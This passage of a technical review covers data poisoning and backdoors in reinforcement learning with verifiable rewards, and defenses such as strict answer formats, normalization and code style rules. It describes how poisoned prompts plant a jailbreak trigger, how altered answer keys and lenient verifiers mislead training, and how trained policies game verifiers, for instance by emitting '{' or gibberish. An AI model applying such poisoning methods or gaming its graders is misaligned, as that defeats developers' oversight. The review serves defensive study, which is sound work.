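The attacks worked because GRPO computes one advantage for the whole output and applies it to every token. If a correct answer gets +1, so does the attacker's phrase before it. However, these attackers wrote complete answers and put them straight into training. In ordinary RLVR the policy generates its own answers, so an attacker would first have to get it to produce the phrase.

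Blagoev and colleagues also tested two defenses, one using a language model as a judge and the other checking how probable each answer was under the model being trained. These stopped every attack except one that rewarded needlessly long reasoning. The researchers thought stopping that attack would require a limit on length. DAPO already has such a limit, with a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens.

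### A backdoor that leaves the verifier alone

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO with rule-based rewards as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning", because it uses no human preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. But an attacker can still supply prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR*, the most direct test of such an attack so far, added about 200 poisoned prompts to ordinary training sets and left the verifier untouched.

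Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. The prompt's instructions, which also served as the trigger, led the model either to respond to both or to refuse and stop. A refusal left the problem unsolved and failed the check. A model that complied and solved the problem passed, because the verifier checked only the final answer, not any harmful text before or after it.

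Suppose two of eight answers comply and solve the problem, while six refuse. Each compliant answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. Both rewarded solutions are correct, so the verifier is working correctly. Requiring an answer even helps the attacker, because a refusal that stops before giving one can never earn the reward.

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three from the Qwen2.5 family, one Mistral and one Llama 3. They used about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, so poisoned prompts made up roughly 1.5% to 2.4% of each mixture. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models, with clean training first and poisoned training second.

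| Training task | Attack success with trigger | Safety score without trigger | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.3 → 70.9 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 50.9 → 51.2 |
| Science | 15.4 → 66.8 | 31.1 → 30.9 | 36.5 → 36.6 |
| Programming | 15.2 → 69.3 | 31.1 → 31.0 | 34.7 → 34.8 |

The safety score combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. No model's safety score differed by more than 0.6 points between clean and poisoned training, and task accuracy never differed by more than 1.4 points. A developer who looked only at these two measures would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

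An attack counts as successful on a request if any of eight sampled answers is harmful, so an average success rate of 69% is compatible with a rate per answer anywhere between about 14% and 69%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean score for harmful behavior still rose substantially, from 0.05 to 0.35.

The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, with success rates of 84.2% after mathematics training and 79.6% after programming training. Success was slightly higher when the model reasoned for longer. The harmful text often came near the end, so checking only the first part of an output would often miss it. Four existing defenses against jailbreaks and backdoors, none of which restricted the form of the output, reduced attack success by only about 10% on average.

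The attack has practical limits. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which is easier to spot than a single odd word, and the researchers got it to work only for a general jailbreak. They also had to choose the prompts carefully, and without one of their selection steps, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. A developer could probably catch many such prompts by requiring a format for the tasks as well as the answers, for example by rejecting any mathematics problem that comes with an unrelated request.

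### Restricting the whole output

A required format can cover the model's entire output. A mask that allows the model to write only an integer keeps it from writing harmful text, but also from writing out its reasoning, which is a serious loss for some problems.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a strict answer format can limit which problems a language model can solve. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before each token. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to decide in a single step and can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can compute. Deciding whether a network of one-way links has a path from one point to another is widely believed to lie outside that class. A model that writes out its reasoning gets another step with every token, and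 a suitably built model can simulate any ordinary computation this way.

The proof covers only grammars with a finite set of possible outputs, and it concerns problems of unlimited size. Developers can't use it to predict which school or competition problems a particular model would fail. How much required formats reduce accuracy in practice is a separate and disputed question.

Banerjee and colleagues restore the model's ability to work through a problem by letting it reason freely and applying the grammar only between two markers around the answer. But this also brings back the unconstrained text that *Hail to the Thief* and *Backdoors in RLVR* exploited.

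In the proof, the reasoning consists of symbols from a fixed list, each recording a step of a computation, rather than free text. A developer could in principle require something similar, such as a chain of equations, which would leave little room for a harmful essay. But this works only when someone can specify in advance what useful reasoning looks like. Nguyen and colleagues note that a constraint on reasoning may remove good paths as well as bad ones, so in general its effect on accuracy is unpredictable.

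Removing the written reasoning also removes evidence that a monitor could read. Models can do some reasoning without writing it down, and Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* proposes that AI companies track how much. A poisoned model limited to short answers might therefore still work out when to misbehave.

One compromise lets the model reason freely but passes only the strictly formatted field to the user or the next program. Like a formatter applied at deployment, this protects the recipient but doesn't change how the model behaves. Whatever training reinforced in the reasoning may appear later in ordinary conversation, where answers can't be restricted to a strict format such as an integer.

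### When the answer key is wrong

No answer format can correct a wrong reference answer. If an attacker changes the reference answer from 19 to 20, the verifier rewards 20 and rejects 19, even though both are validly formatted integers.

The model learns the wrong answer only if it sometimes produces it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *inactive* if the model can't generate it. Every answer the model gives then fails, so the task is wasted. If the model sometimes gives the wrong answer, the label is *active*, and training reinforces that answer.

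Strict formats can make wrong entries in an answer key more harmful. If the answer must be one of four options, the model will probably choose each wrong option sometimes. An option that it picks 10% of the time has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 answers. The developer can apply the format to the answer key too, but this mostly catches malformed entries that the model would never have produced. It misses the entries that affect training, because they look like ordinary answers.

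Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reference answers that were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with a clean answer key, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Earlier studies had suggested that models learn almost as well from bad answer keys as from good ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely cited dataset were correct, and they removed these before training their model.

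Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell by only 1.5% when 10% of the answer key was wrong. A poisoner would change far fewer answers, so a few hundred altered ones among many thousands might not show up in overall accuracy.

A result from Rad and colleagues helps explain how such a small amount of poison could still work on the targeted tasks. They define J as the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of incorrect answers that pass. Training favors correct answers when J is positive, and incorrect answers take over when it is negative. Suppose an attacker alters the answer key for 2% of the tasks, and 30% of the model's incorrect answers on those tasks match the altered key. J is then −0.3 on those tasks, but if the verifier is perfect elsewhere, the average over the dataset is still about 0.97.

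The clean tasks may offset some of the damage, because everything the model learns goes into the same weights. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy improved at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labeled problems. They used this to correct the answer key automatically. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes steadily more common, their method adopts it as the new reference answer. Across various amounts of label noise, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 to 3.9 points.

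However, their theoretical analysis assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. An attacker can choose problems where the opposite is true, and the majority vote would then favor the poisoned answer. Clean tasks would also help less if the attacker altered every problem on one narrow subject, since few of the remaining problems would teach the model the right method.

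Solving the problems again independently is a better check, and integer answers make the results easy to compare. But a match confirms only that the final integer is right. In DAPO's example, a second solver would have found 19 and approved the entry without noticing the mistake in the original answer.

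## What do required formats cost in accuracy and in range of tasks?

Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model with no room to write out its reasoning can't solve some problems. Most required formats do leave room for reasoning somewhere, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether these formats also lower accuracy. The measured losses range from zero to more than 40 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from how each study set up its comparison.

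### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five language models school mathematics problems and two kinds of puzzle. Accuracy usually fell when the models had to answer in a format such as JSON, and stricter rules tended to lower it further. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 75% of the mathematics problems in plain text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON sometimes improved accuracy. The researchers suspected that a short list of permitted answers prevents some mistakes.

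In one of the puzzles, the model has to join the last letters of several words. With JSON mode on, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response. Its low score was therefore due more to answering before reasoning than to the JSON format itself.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" but never named a tool or mentioned JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran three of the tasks on Llama 3. Accuracy was slightly higher with an enforced structure than without one: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. Kurt's employer sells software for structured output, so it has an interest in this result, but the complaint about mismatched prompts is fair.

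### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, asking for a format lowered the six open models' scores by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, lowered them by another 1.6 points. Enforcement raised the share of well-formed outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

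The models may have lost accuracy because they wrote less. The formatted output was shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question in 71% of cases, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Giving the model a separate reasoning phase before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Models trained with RLVR usually reason before they answer, so a format that applies only to the final answer should have little effect on their accuracy.

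Three of the newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy or improved when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON did not lower its accuracy on the same problems, so a model that performs well with one format may still fail badly with another.

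Nguyen and colleagues also attribute the loss of accuracy to the prompt. They tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and found that enforcement generally matched or improved accuracy. This fits their proof that masking can't make a permitted correct answer less likely if the reasoning before it stays the same. Part of the gain comes from scoring, since they count a correct answer as wrong if the software can't extract it, and enforcement prevents that. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from adding facts about the task to the grammar. For example, the grammar can require exactly four letters when the task is to join the last letters of four names.

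*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. With so few models, the Llama result dominates the pattern, but it is a good reason to test a model before enforcing a format on it.

Required formats can greatly reduce the accuracy of very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, which tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing a JSON schema with room only for the answer lowered average accuracy to 11.0%, from 19.7% when the models were merely asked for JSON. One model lost 20 percentage points, while another lost none. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out such losses, because the schema also prevented any reasoning the models might have written before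 answering.

In another experiment from the same paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the schema, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct, a drop that a developer monitoring only validity would have missed. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Masking alone should not cause this drop, because the model's free outputs already satisfied the schema, leaving almost nothing for a mask to remove. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the validity test, for example about field order or spacing, or the decoding software may have had a fault.

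### How much the format demands

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models the same 100 hard mathematics problems with increasingly elaborate JSON schemas. The smallest schema had only an answer field. The largest took 1,774 characters to describe and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, explain its approach and verify each step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

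| Model | Free-form reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field added | List of steps | Largest schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the schema had only an answer field and recovered fully when a reasoning field was added. The other two models did much better than GPT-4o with the answer-only schema, perhaps because nothing enforced it and they could still reason outside the JSON.

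Haiku did poorly with the largest schema mostly because it ran out of tokens. In a related experiment, it reached its 2,048-token limit in 49% of its answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 cut its loss from 36.2 points to 4.7. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without ever reaching the token limit, and a higher limit barely helped. Fan concludes that producing an elaborate format competes with reasoning when a model is already near the limit of its ability. Schema size may also explain why Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in *The Format Tax*, where the formats had little more than a reasoning section and an answer.

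The evidence on stronger models is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally scored 93% with the largest schema, about the same as without it, but two later reruns gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's servers. Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of seven problems out of 133, which is too few to rule out chance.

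A more elaborate format can preserve accuracy if it leaves enough room for reasoning. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a logic system whose JSON output begins each main part with a free-text reasoning field. The system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

This result is awkward for a defense against poisoning, because the formats that hurt performance least are the ones with free-text fields that an attacker can use.

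### When the format affects the reward

All these studies tested finished models. During training, a format rule also changes which answers the model learns from.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) applied reinforcement learning to base models, which have had no training in following instructions. It compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also gave −1 to any answer that broke the format, for example by leaving the final result unboxed. Under the format rule, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but did worse later in training.

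A format penalty can work against correctness. Suppose a model writes eight answers. Four are correct but unboxed, two are wrong but boxed, and two are wrong and unboxed. If only correctness counts, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Now suppose every unboxed answer gets a reward of −1 and every wrong boxed answer gets 0. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the wrong boxed answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct unboxed ones get −0.58. Training therefore moves the model away from the four correct answers.

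One possible remedy is to teach the format first, by having the model imitate correctly formatted solutions. When Zeng and colleagues did this with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, its accuracy was higher at the start of reinforcement learning but reached a lower ceiling, and 500 steps of imitation did more damage than 100. The solutions were short, though, so the model may have learned to reason briefly. Longer examples in the same format might do less harm.

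A format reward can also discourage useful actions. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos and can request particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to guess instead of requesting frames, because each request risked a formatting error while a guess reliably earned the format reward. The developers removed the format reward.

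*SSRL* (2025) instead reports a benefit from a required format. Its models search their own knowledge before answering, and the format reward required them to think, search and gather information in stages. The reward improved results on every benchmark, and without it the responses became much longer. This format prescribed a useful way of working, unlike a required box around the answer, which only helps the verifier find it.

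Enforcing the format during generation, known as constrained decoding, might avoid the penalty problem, since every answer would be well formed. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found that constrained decoding often helps base models but often makes instruction-tuned models worse at generation tasks. They did not test it during reinforcement learning.

### Fewer different answers

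Accuracy is the wrong measure when many answers are equally good. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to name a tree, a color and other everyday things, first in ordinary chat and then in JSON. When told to pick a word, the models replied "serendipity" 41% of the time in chat and 64% of the time in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Enforcing the JSON format hardly narrowed the choice any further.

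XML narrowed the range of answers about as much as JSON did, but asking for answers in square brackets made them slightly more varied. Parikh thinks models learn to give a narrower range of answers mainly while training to use software tools, which usually take JSON or XML.

If a format makes a model choose the same solution more often during reinforcement learning, the model has fewer chances to discover a better one. But Parikh measured single words from finished models, so the result is only weak evidence about what might happen to solutions during training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* gives more direct evidence that a strict format can hinder exploration, though it measured accuracy and response length, not the number of different solutions.

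Less variety doesn't necessarily make a model safer, because an attacker may have chosen the answer it usually gives. A format can also switch a model from one default to another. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted that preference, but a planted one could behave the same way, and a developer who tested the model only in chat would miss it.

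### Tasks without a short answer

A strict answer field works best when a question has one short answer that a program can compare with a key. Many arithmetic and competition problems have such answers, as do questions that ask for a date or a value from a document. Zeng and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics problems of this kind.

People who build mathematics datasets for RLVR commonly leave out proofs. A problem that asks for a proof that √2 is irrational already states the conclusion, so checking the last line doesn't test the argument. They often drop questions with several parts too, because a verifier that extracts one final answer leaves the other parts unchecked. True-or-false questions are a poor fit because a random guess is right half the time. Even with four options, at least one of eight random guesses will be right about 90% of the time, and training then reinforces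 whatever reasoning preceded the correct guess.

Developers can rewrite some of these problems by removing the options from a multiple-choice question or by asking for a number, as in DAPO's conversion of answers to integers. Removing the options doesn't work for a question such as "Which of these statements is true?", which makes no sense without them. Replacing a proof with a calculation also changes the skill that the model practices.

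Proof languages such as Lean offer another way to train on proofs, because a program can check every step. But most theorems have many valid proofs, so the verifier still accepts a large set of outputs, none of them canonical. Coding tasks checked by tests have no canonical answer either, because many different programs can pass.

Essays and designs usually lack a reliable check, so developers rely on human judges or another language model. Required formats can also lower the quality of this work. When Lee and colleagues had five models write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the scores given by a judging model fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had become worse. Writing freely and converting the text afterwards recovered much of the loss in most of the models, but a separate reasoning phase did not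 reliably help.

A model trained with RLVR only on short-answer tasks can also improve on other tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained each model on about 8,000 mathematics problems and report that it also did well on tests of general knowledge, science and following instructions. However, a program can check the answers to those tests too, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would do at writing or design.

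### Why general code has no canonical form

No algorithm can convert every program in a general-purpose language to an ideal canonical form, in which two programs have the same text exactly when they return the same value for every input.

The following two functions, defined for any program M, show why. The helper `stops_within(M, k)` runs M for at most k steps and returns whether M finished.

```python
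def p(k):
    return 1 if stops_within(M, k) else 0

def q(k):
    return 0
```

Both functions always finish. If M never stops, `p` returns 0 for every k, like `q`. If M does stop, `p` returns 1 once k is large enough, so the two functions differ. An algorithm that computed the ideal canonical form could therefore determine whether M ever stops by comparing the canonical versions of `p` and `q`. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can compute the ideal canonical form.

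In principle, each group of equivalent programs still has a canonical form, such as the shortest program, with ties broken alphabetically. But no algorithm can always find it.

Training tasks are more limited than this, because the inputs have a maximum size and the program has a time limit. A developer could therefore, in principle, compare two functions by trying every possible input. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and testing a billion per second would take around 10^22 years.

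In some restricted languages, software can compute a true canonical form, though sometimes at a high price.

| Restricted language | Canonical form | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with whole-number coefficients | Multiply out, combine like terms and sort them | A product of 30 short factors can expand to a billion terms |
| True-or-false formulas | A reduced decision diagram with the variables in a fixed order | Some formulas need enormous diagrams |
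| Basic regular expressions, which describe text patterns | The smallest deterministic state machine, with its states numbered in a fixed order | The machine can be exponentially larger than the expression |
| Database queries that only join tables and test for equality | The smallest equivalent query, with standard names | Finding it can be very slow for large queries |

The regular expressions `(a|b)*` and `(a*b*)*` both match any string made up of a's and b's, including the empty string, so both reduce to the same one-state machine. If the verifier accepted only a standard description of that machine, an attacker could not use the choice between the two expressions.

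These languages also limit what an answer can do. None of the four can write to a file, so none can express the logging code in version C of the averaging function. For the same reason, regular expressions can't implement a payroll system. A developer can require a restricted language for a self-contained piece of work, such as a text filter or a database lookup, but the rest of the program needs a general-purpose language.

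## Does normalizing an answer before grading remove a poison?

When a task has no canonical form for its answers, a developer can normalize the verifier's copy of each answer before grading it. Most mathematics verifiers already do this to avoid rejecting correct answers. Code formatters and language models can similarly normalize programs and prose. A poisoned verifier can only reward features that remain in its copy, so the protection depends on which features normalization removes.

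### One answer, three steps

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the model finishes with "so the probability is `\boxed{0.5}`." A typical verifier handles this in three steps.

1. *Extraction.* The software finds the last box and takes its contents, "0.5". The reasoning drops out here, and so does the period that ends the sentence.
2. *Normalization.* It removes spaces, dollar signs and similar decoration, and replaces some typesetting commands with simpler ones that mean the same thing.
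3. *Comparison.* As text, "0.5" and "1/2" differ. As numbers they are equal, so a verifier that converts both to numbers accepts the answer.

If the model puts the period inside the box and writes "0.5.", a normalizer that strips final punctuation leaves the grade unchanged. Without that step, the answer probably fails, because Python can't parse "0.5." as a number. Python does parse "5." as 5, so the same habit doesn't affect the grade when the answer is a whole number. Reward then depends on punctuation for some questions and not others, which is the kind of link a poisoner would want, though here it arises by accident.

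### What rule-based verifiers reject

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how common such accidents are. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied 43 kinds of rewriting. Some rewrites keep the meaning, such as adding a newline, and others change it, such as adding one to the number, so the right verdict is known in advance. Four verifiers produced 307,420 verdicts, and Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle.

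| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

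Both Math-Verify settings rejected 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction when a period or a newline followed it. The cascade crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers, but it accepted all those it could read.

The last two rows of the table show the same library with different settings, and the two settings gave different results on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A supplier could favor one way of writing answers by changing a setting, and the change would look like an ordinary configuration choice.

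Xin generated the variants mechanically, so the percentages don't show how often real models write such answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers on the output of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. On four mathematics datasets, at least 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the correct answers. On a dataset of general science questions, the three verifiers accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers. A typical rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4.

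Such rejections slow training down. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

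During reinforcement learning, the same verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all sampled answers. Early on, it found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, though only 35% actually had none. Its mistakes therefore left about 15% of the problems with no learning signal. TinyV is a small language model that rechecks the answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised the average score after training from 51.82 to 54.46 and added 6% to the time per training step.

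Better normalization can therefore improve accuracy, unlike many of the required formats discussed earlier. It also reduces the number of accidental errors, which makes deliberate ones easier to notice.

### What happens when the comparison is too lenient

The cascade in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. Adding one to a reference answer of 9,999 gives a relative difference slightly above that limit, while adding one to 10,000 gives a difference exactly at it. So the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected them all.

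A numeric tolerance undoes some of the protection that a strict integer field provides. If the reference answer is 1,000,000, the cascade accepts all 201 integers from 999,900 to 1,000,100. The choice among them can hold about 7.7 bits, which is enough to carry a small signal or to teach a model to round up. Developers can avoid this by comparing integers exactly and allowing a tolerance only when the question asks for an approximation.

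Using a language model to recognize equivalent answers brings a larger risk. Huang and colleagues had one recheck the answers that the rules rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the checker, the trained policy averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 with rules alone. Fine-tuning the same model to judge answers better raised its recall on a fixed set of rejected answers from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training iterations, however, the policy learned to produce a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted, and its real performance fell.

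The version without fine-tuning showed no such problem during training, but in separate tests it accepted empty symbols in place of an answer 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. A verifier that outputs only a verdict, with no written reasoning first, did much better, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

A parser that accepts only numbers would have rejected the "{" before it reached a language model. But it would also have rejected the correct answers written in words that the language model was meant to recognize. For a numerical dataset, the strict parser is safer. For general science, where rules miss about half of the correct answers, a developer may have to accept the risk or rewrite the questions.

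### Passing on only the number

In the keyword experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier rewarded any answer containing "Certainly" or "python". The researchers also built verifiers that rejected correct answers because of their format or language, and others that rewarded near misses or outputs of a certain length. They sorted the results into three kinds. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up with roughly normal accuracy. In a *plateau*, accuracy levels off too low, and in a *collapse* it falls.

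A developer could put a trusted extractor in front of a suspect verifier and pass on only the boxed number. Nobody appears to have trained a model on these verifiers with this defense in place, but the rule behind each error shows whether the error could still occur when the verifier receives only that number. The accuracy figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, which reached 93.5% with a correct verifier.

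| What the verifier does wrong | Result without stripping | OLMo3 accuracy | Would the error survive stripping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards any output containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 54.3% | No |
| Rewards any output containing "python" | Collapse | 2.0% | No |
| Rejects correct answers that use the LaTeX marker `\[` | Delay | 93.0% | No |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Delay | – | No |
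| Rewards outputs of a certain length | Mostly delay | – | No |
| Rewards numbers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 54.3% | Yes |
| Flips some verdicts at random | Mostly delay | 80.0–89.7% | Yes |

Suppose a group of eight answers has two correct ones without the keyword "Certainly", two wrong ones that open with it, and four wrong ones without it. A poisoned verifier that receives the full answers passes the two correct ones and the two with the keyword, so all four get an advantage of +1. If the verifier receives only the numbers, it passes only the correct answers, which get +1.73, and all six wrong ones get −0.58.

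The extractor has to reject extra content, as with any required format. Otherwise the policy can write "Certainly 79.637" in the box and still get the reward. Stripping also does nothing about a habit the model already has from its starting weights or copies from poisoned task files.

The rows marked "delay" may be the most useful ones to a poisoner, even though accuracy recovers in them. When the verifier rejected correct answers in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models changed a conspicuous habit in nearly every answer while still learning the arithmetic. An attacker can therefore spread a habit just by rejecting correct answers that lack it, without ever rewarding a wrong one. Stripping the answer to a bare number before grading would prevent this, because the number doesn't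 reveal the language of the reasoning.

Normalization doesn't correct near misses, because the error lies in the number itself. The verifier that accepted them was soon passing almost every answer, so the model had little reason to improve further. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay on only one side of the right answer. Although the verifier now accepted fewer wrong numbers, OLMo3 did even worse, and the researchers think the one-sided reward pushed the model toward overestimating or underestimating. An attacker could use such a range to make a model's price estimates consistently too high, and normalizing the answers would not prevent it.

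Once the developer controls extraction and normalization, comparing two numbers takes one more line of code. The developer then has little reason to run the supplier's verifier on numerical tasks, and needs only the questions and the answer key. Replacing the verifier removes near misses, random flips and keywords as ways to poison the grading, and leaves altered reference answers as the main one.

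Normalizing only some of the time would probably not be enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one on every tenth training step. Accuracy recovered in the runs that had leveled off, but in most cases the models kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

### Formatting, renaming and rewriting code

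In a coding task the program is the answer, so there is no single number to extract. The closest equivalent is for the developer to run the program in an isolated environment and send the verifier only the returned values. The verifier can't then directly reward a layout, a variable name or an import line. But it still sets the test inputs and the time limit, and either can favor one kind of program over another.

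Some verifiers do need to read the source code, for example to judge its quality. Models also learn from code in task files and worked solutions, where an attacker can hide triggers. Developers have three main ways to normalize this code.

A *formatter*, such as Black for Python or Prettier for JavaScript, parses a program into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure without most of its layout. It then prints the tree in a fixed style. Programs that differ only in spacing usually come out identical, but formatting does not remove every other difference. Black keeps comments, for instance, and by default it puts each item of a list on a separate line if there is a comma after the last one.

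*Renaming* replaces the names of local variables with neutral ones such as `v1` and `v2`, in order of appearance. This destroys triggers in names, such as the suffix `_rb` that some published attacks add to variables. The tool must not change any name that the tests or other files use. Renaming also removes information that helps people and models understand the code. Developers can combine it with an analysis that deletes code that never runs, such as a block that executes only if 1 is less than 0.

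Neither method would make these two loops in C look the same:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += v[i];

int i = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (i >= n) break;
    total += v[i];
    i++;
}
```

Both loops add up the same numbers, but the second style is rare. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found it in 1.7% of the C programs in a large public collection. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, their paper, uses unusual but equivalent styles like this one as triggers. Nothing in the code looks foreign or useless, so a reviewer has little reason to flag it. Groups of human reviewers in the study spotted these triggers much less reliably than inserted dead code.

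The third method is to have a language model *rewrite* the code in a standard style. Ye and colleagues tested ten models on this, with 100 poisoned examples for each type of attack. On average, rewriting disrupted inserted triggers (odd names and dead code) in 97% of cases. It disrupted equivalent-style triggers in 63% of cases on average, ranging from 48% to 77% across models. Larger models were not consistently better at it.

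Disrupting 63% of the triggers may not stop the attack. If 5% of the training examples carry a trigger, about 1.8% still carry one after rewriting. In a test on CodeBERT, a small code model, poisoning 1% of the examples with the second loop above gave an attack success rate of 86.3%. The comparison is rough because 63% is an average over several triggers. The examples that lose their trigger also keep their false labels, which might weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output.

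A fixed rule can do much better than a language model if it covers the right feature. Ye and colleagues poisoned 5% of CodeBERT's training examples with the same loop and then imposed different style rules on the code.

| Style rule | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| A different form of the `for` loop | 7.2% |
| A style from another category | 89.0% |
| The trigger's own style | 99.2% |

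A normalization rule is useless if it misses the trigger, and it strengthens the attack if it happens to match the trigger. The developer doesn't know which feature the attacker chose, so the rules would have to cover every kind of variation. Ye and colleagues list 25 patterns of nine types for C, C++ and Java, and note that many more exist, such as using recursion where a simple loop would do.

Normalizing only part of a trigger may not help much either. One of their triggers combined names that begin with an underscore and increments written as `i = i + 1`. Averaged over three poisoning rates, the attack worked 97.4% of the time with both parts present, 95.7% with only the underscore names, and 27.9% with only the increments. A normalizer that standardized only the increments would have barely weakened the attack.

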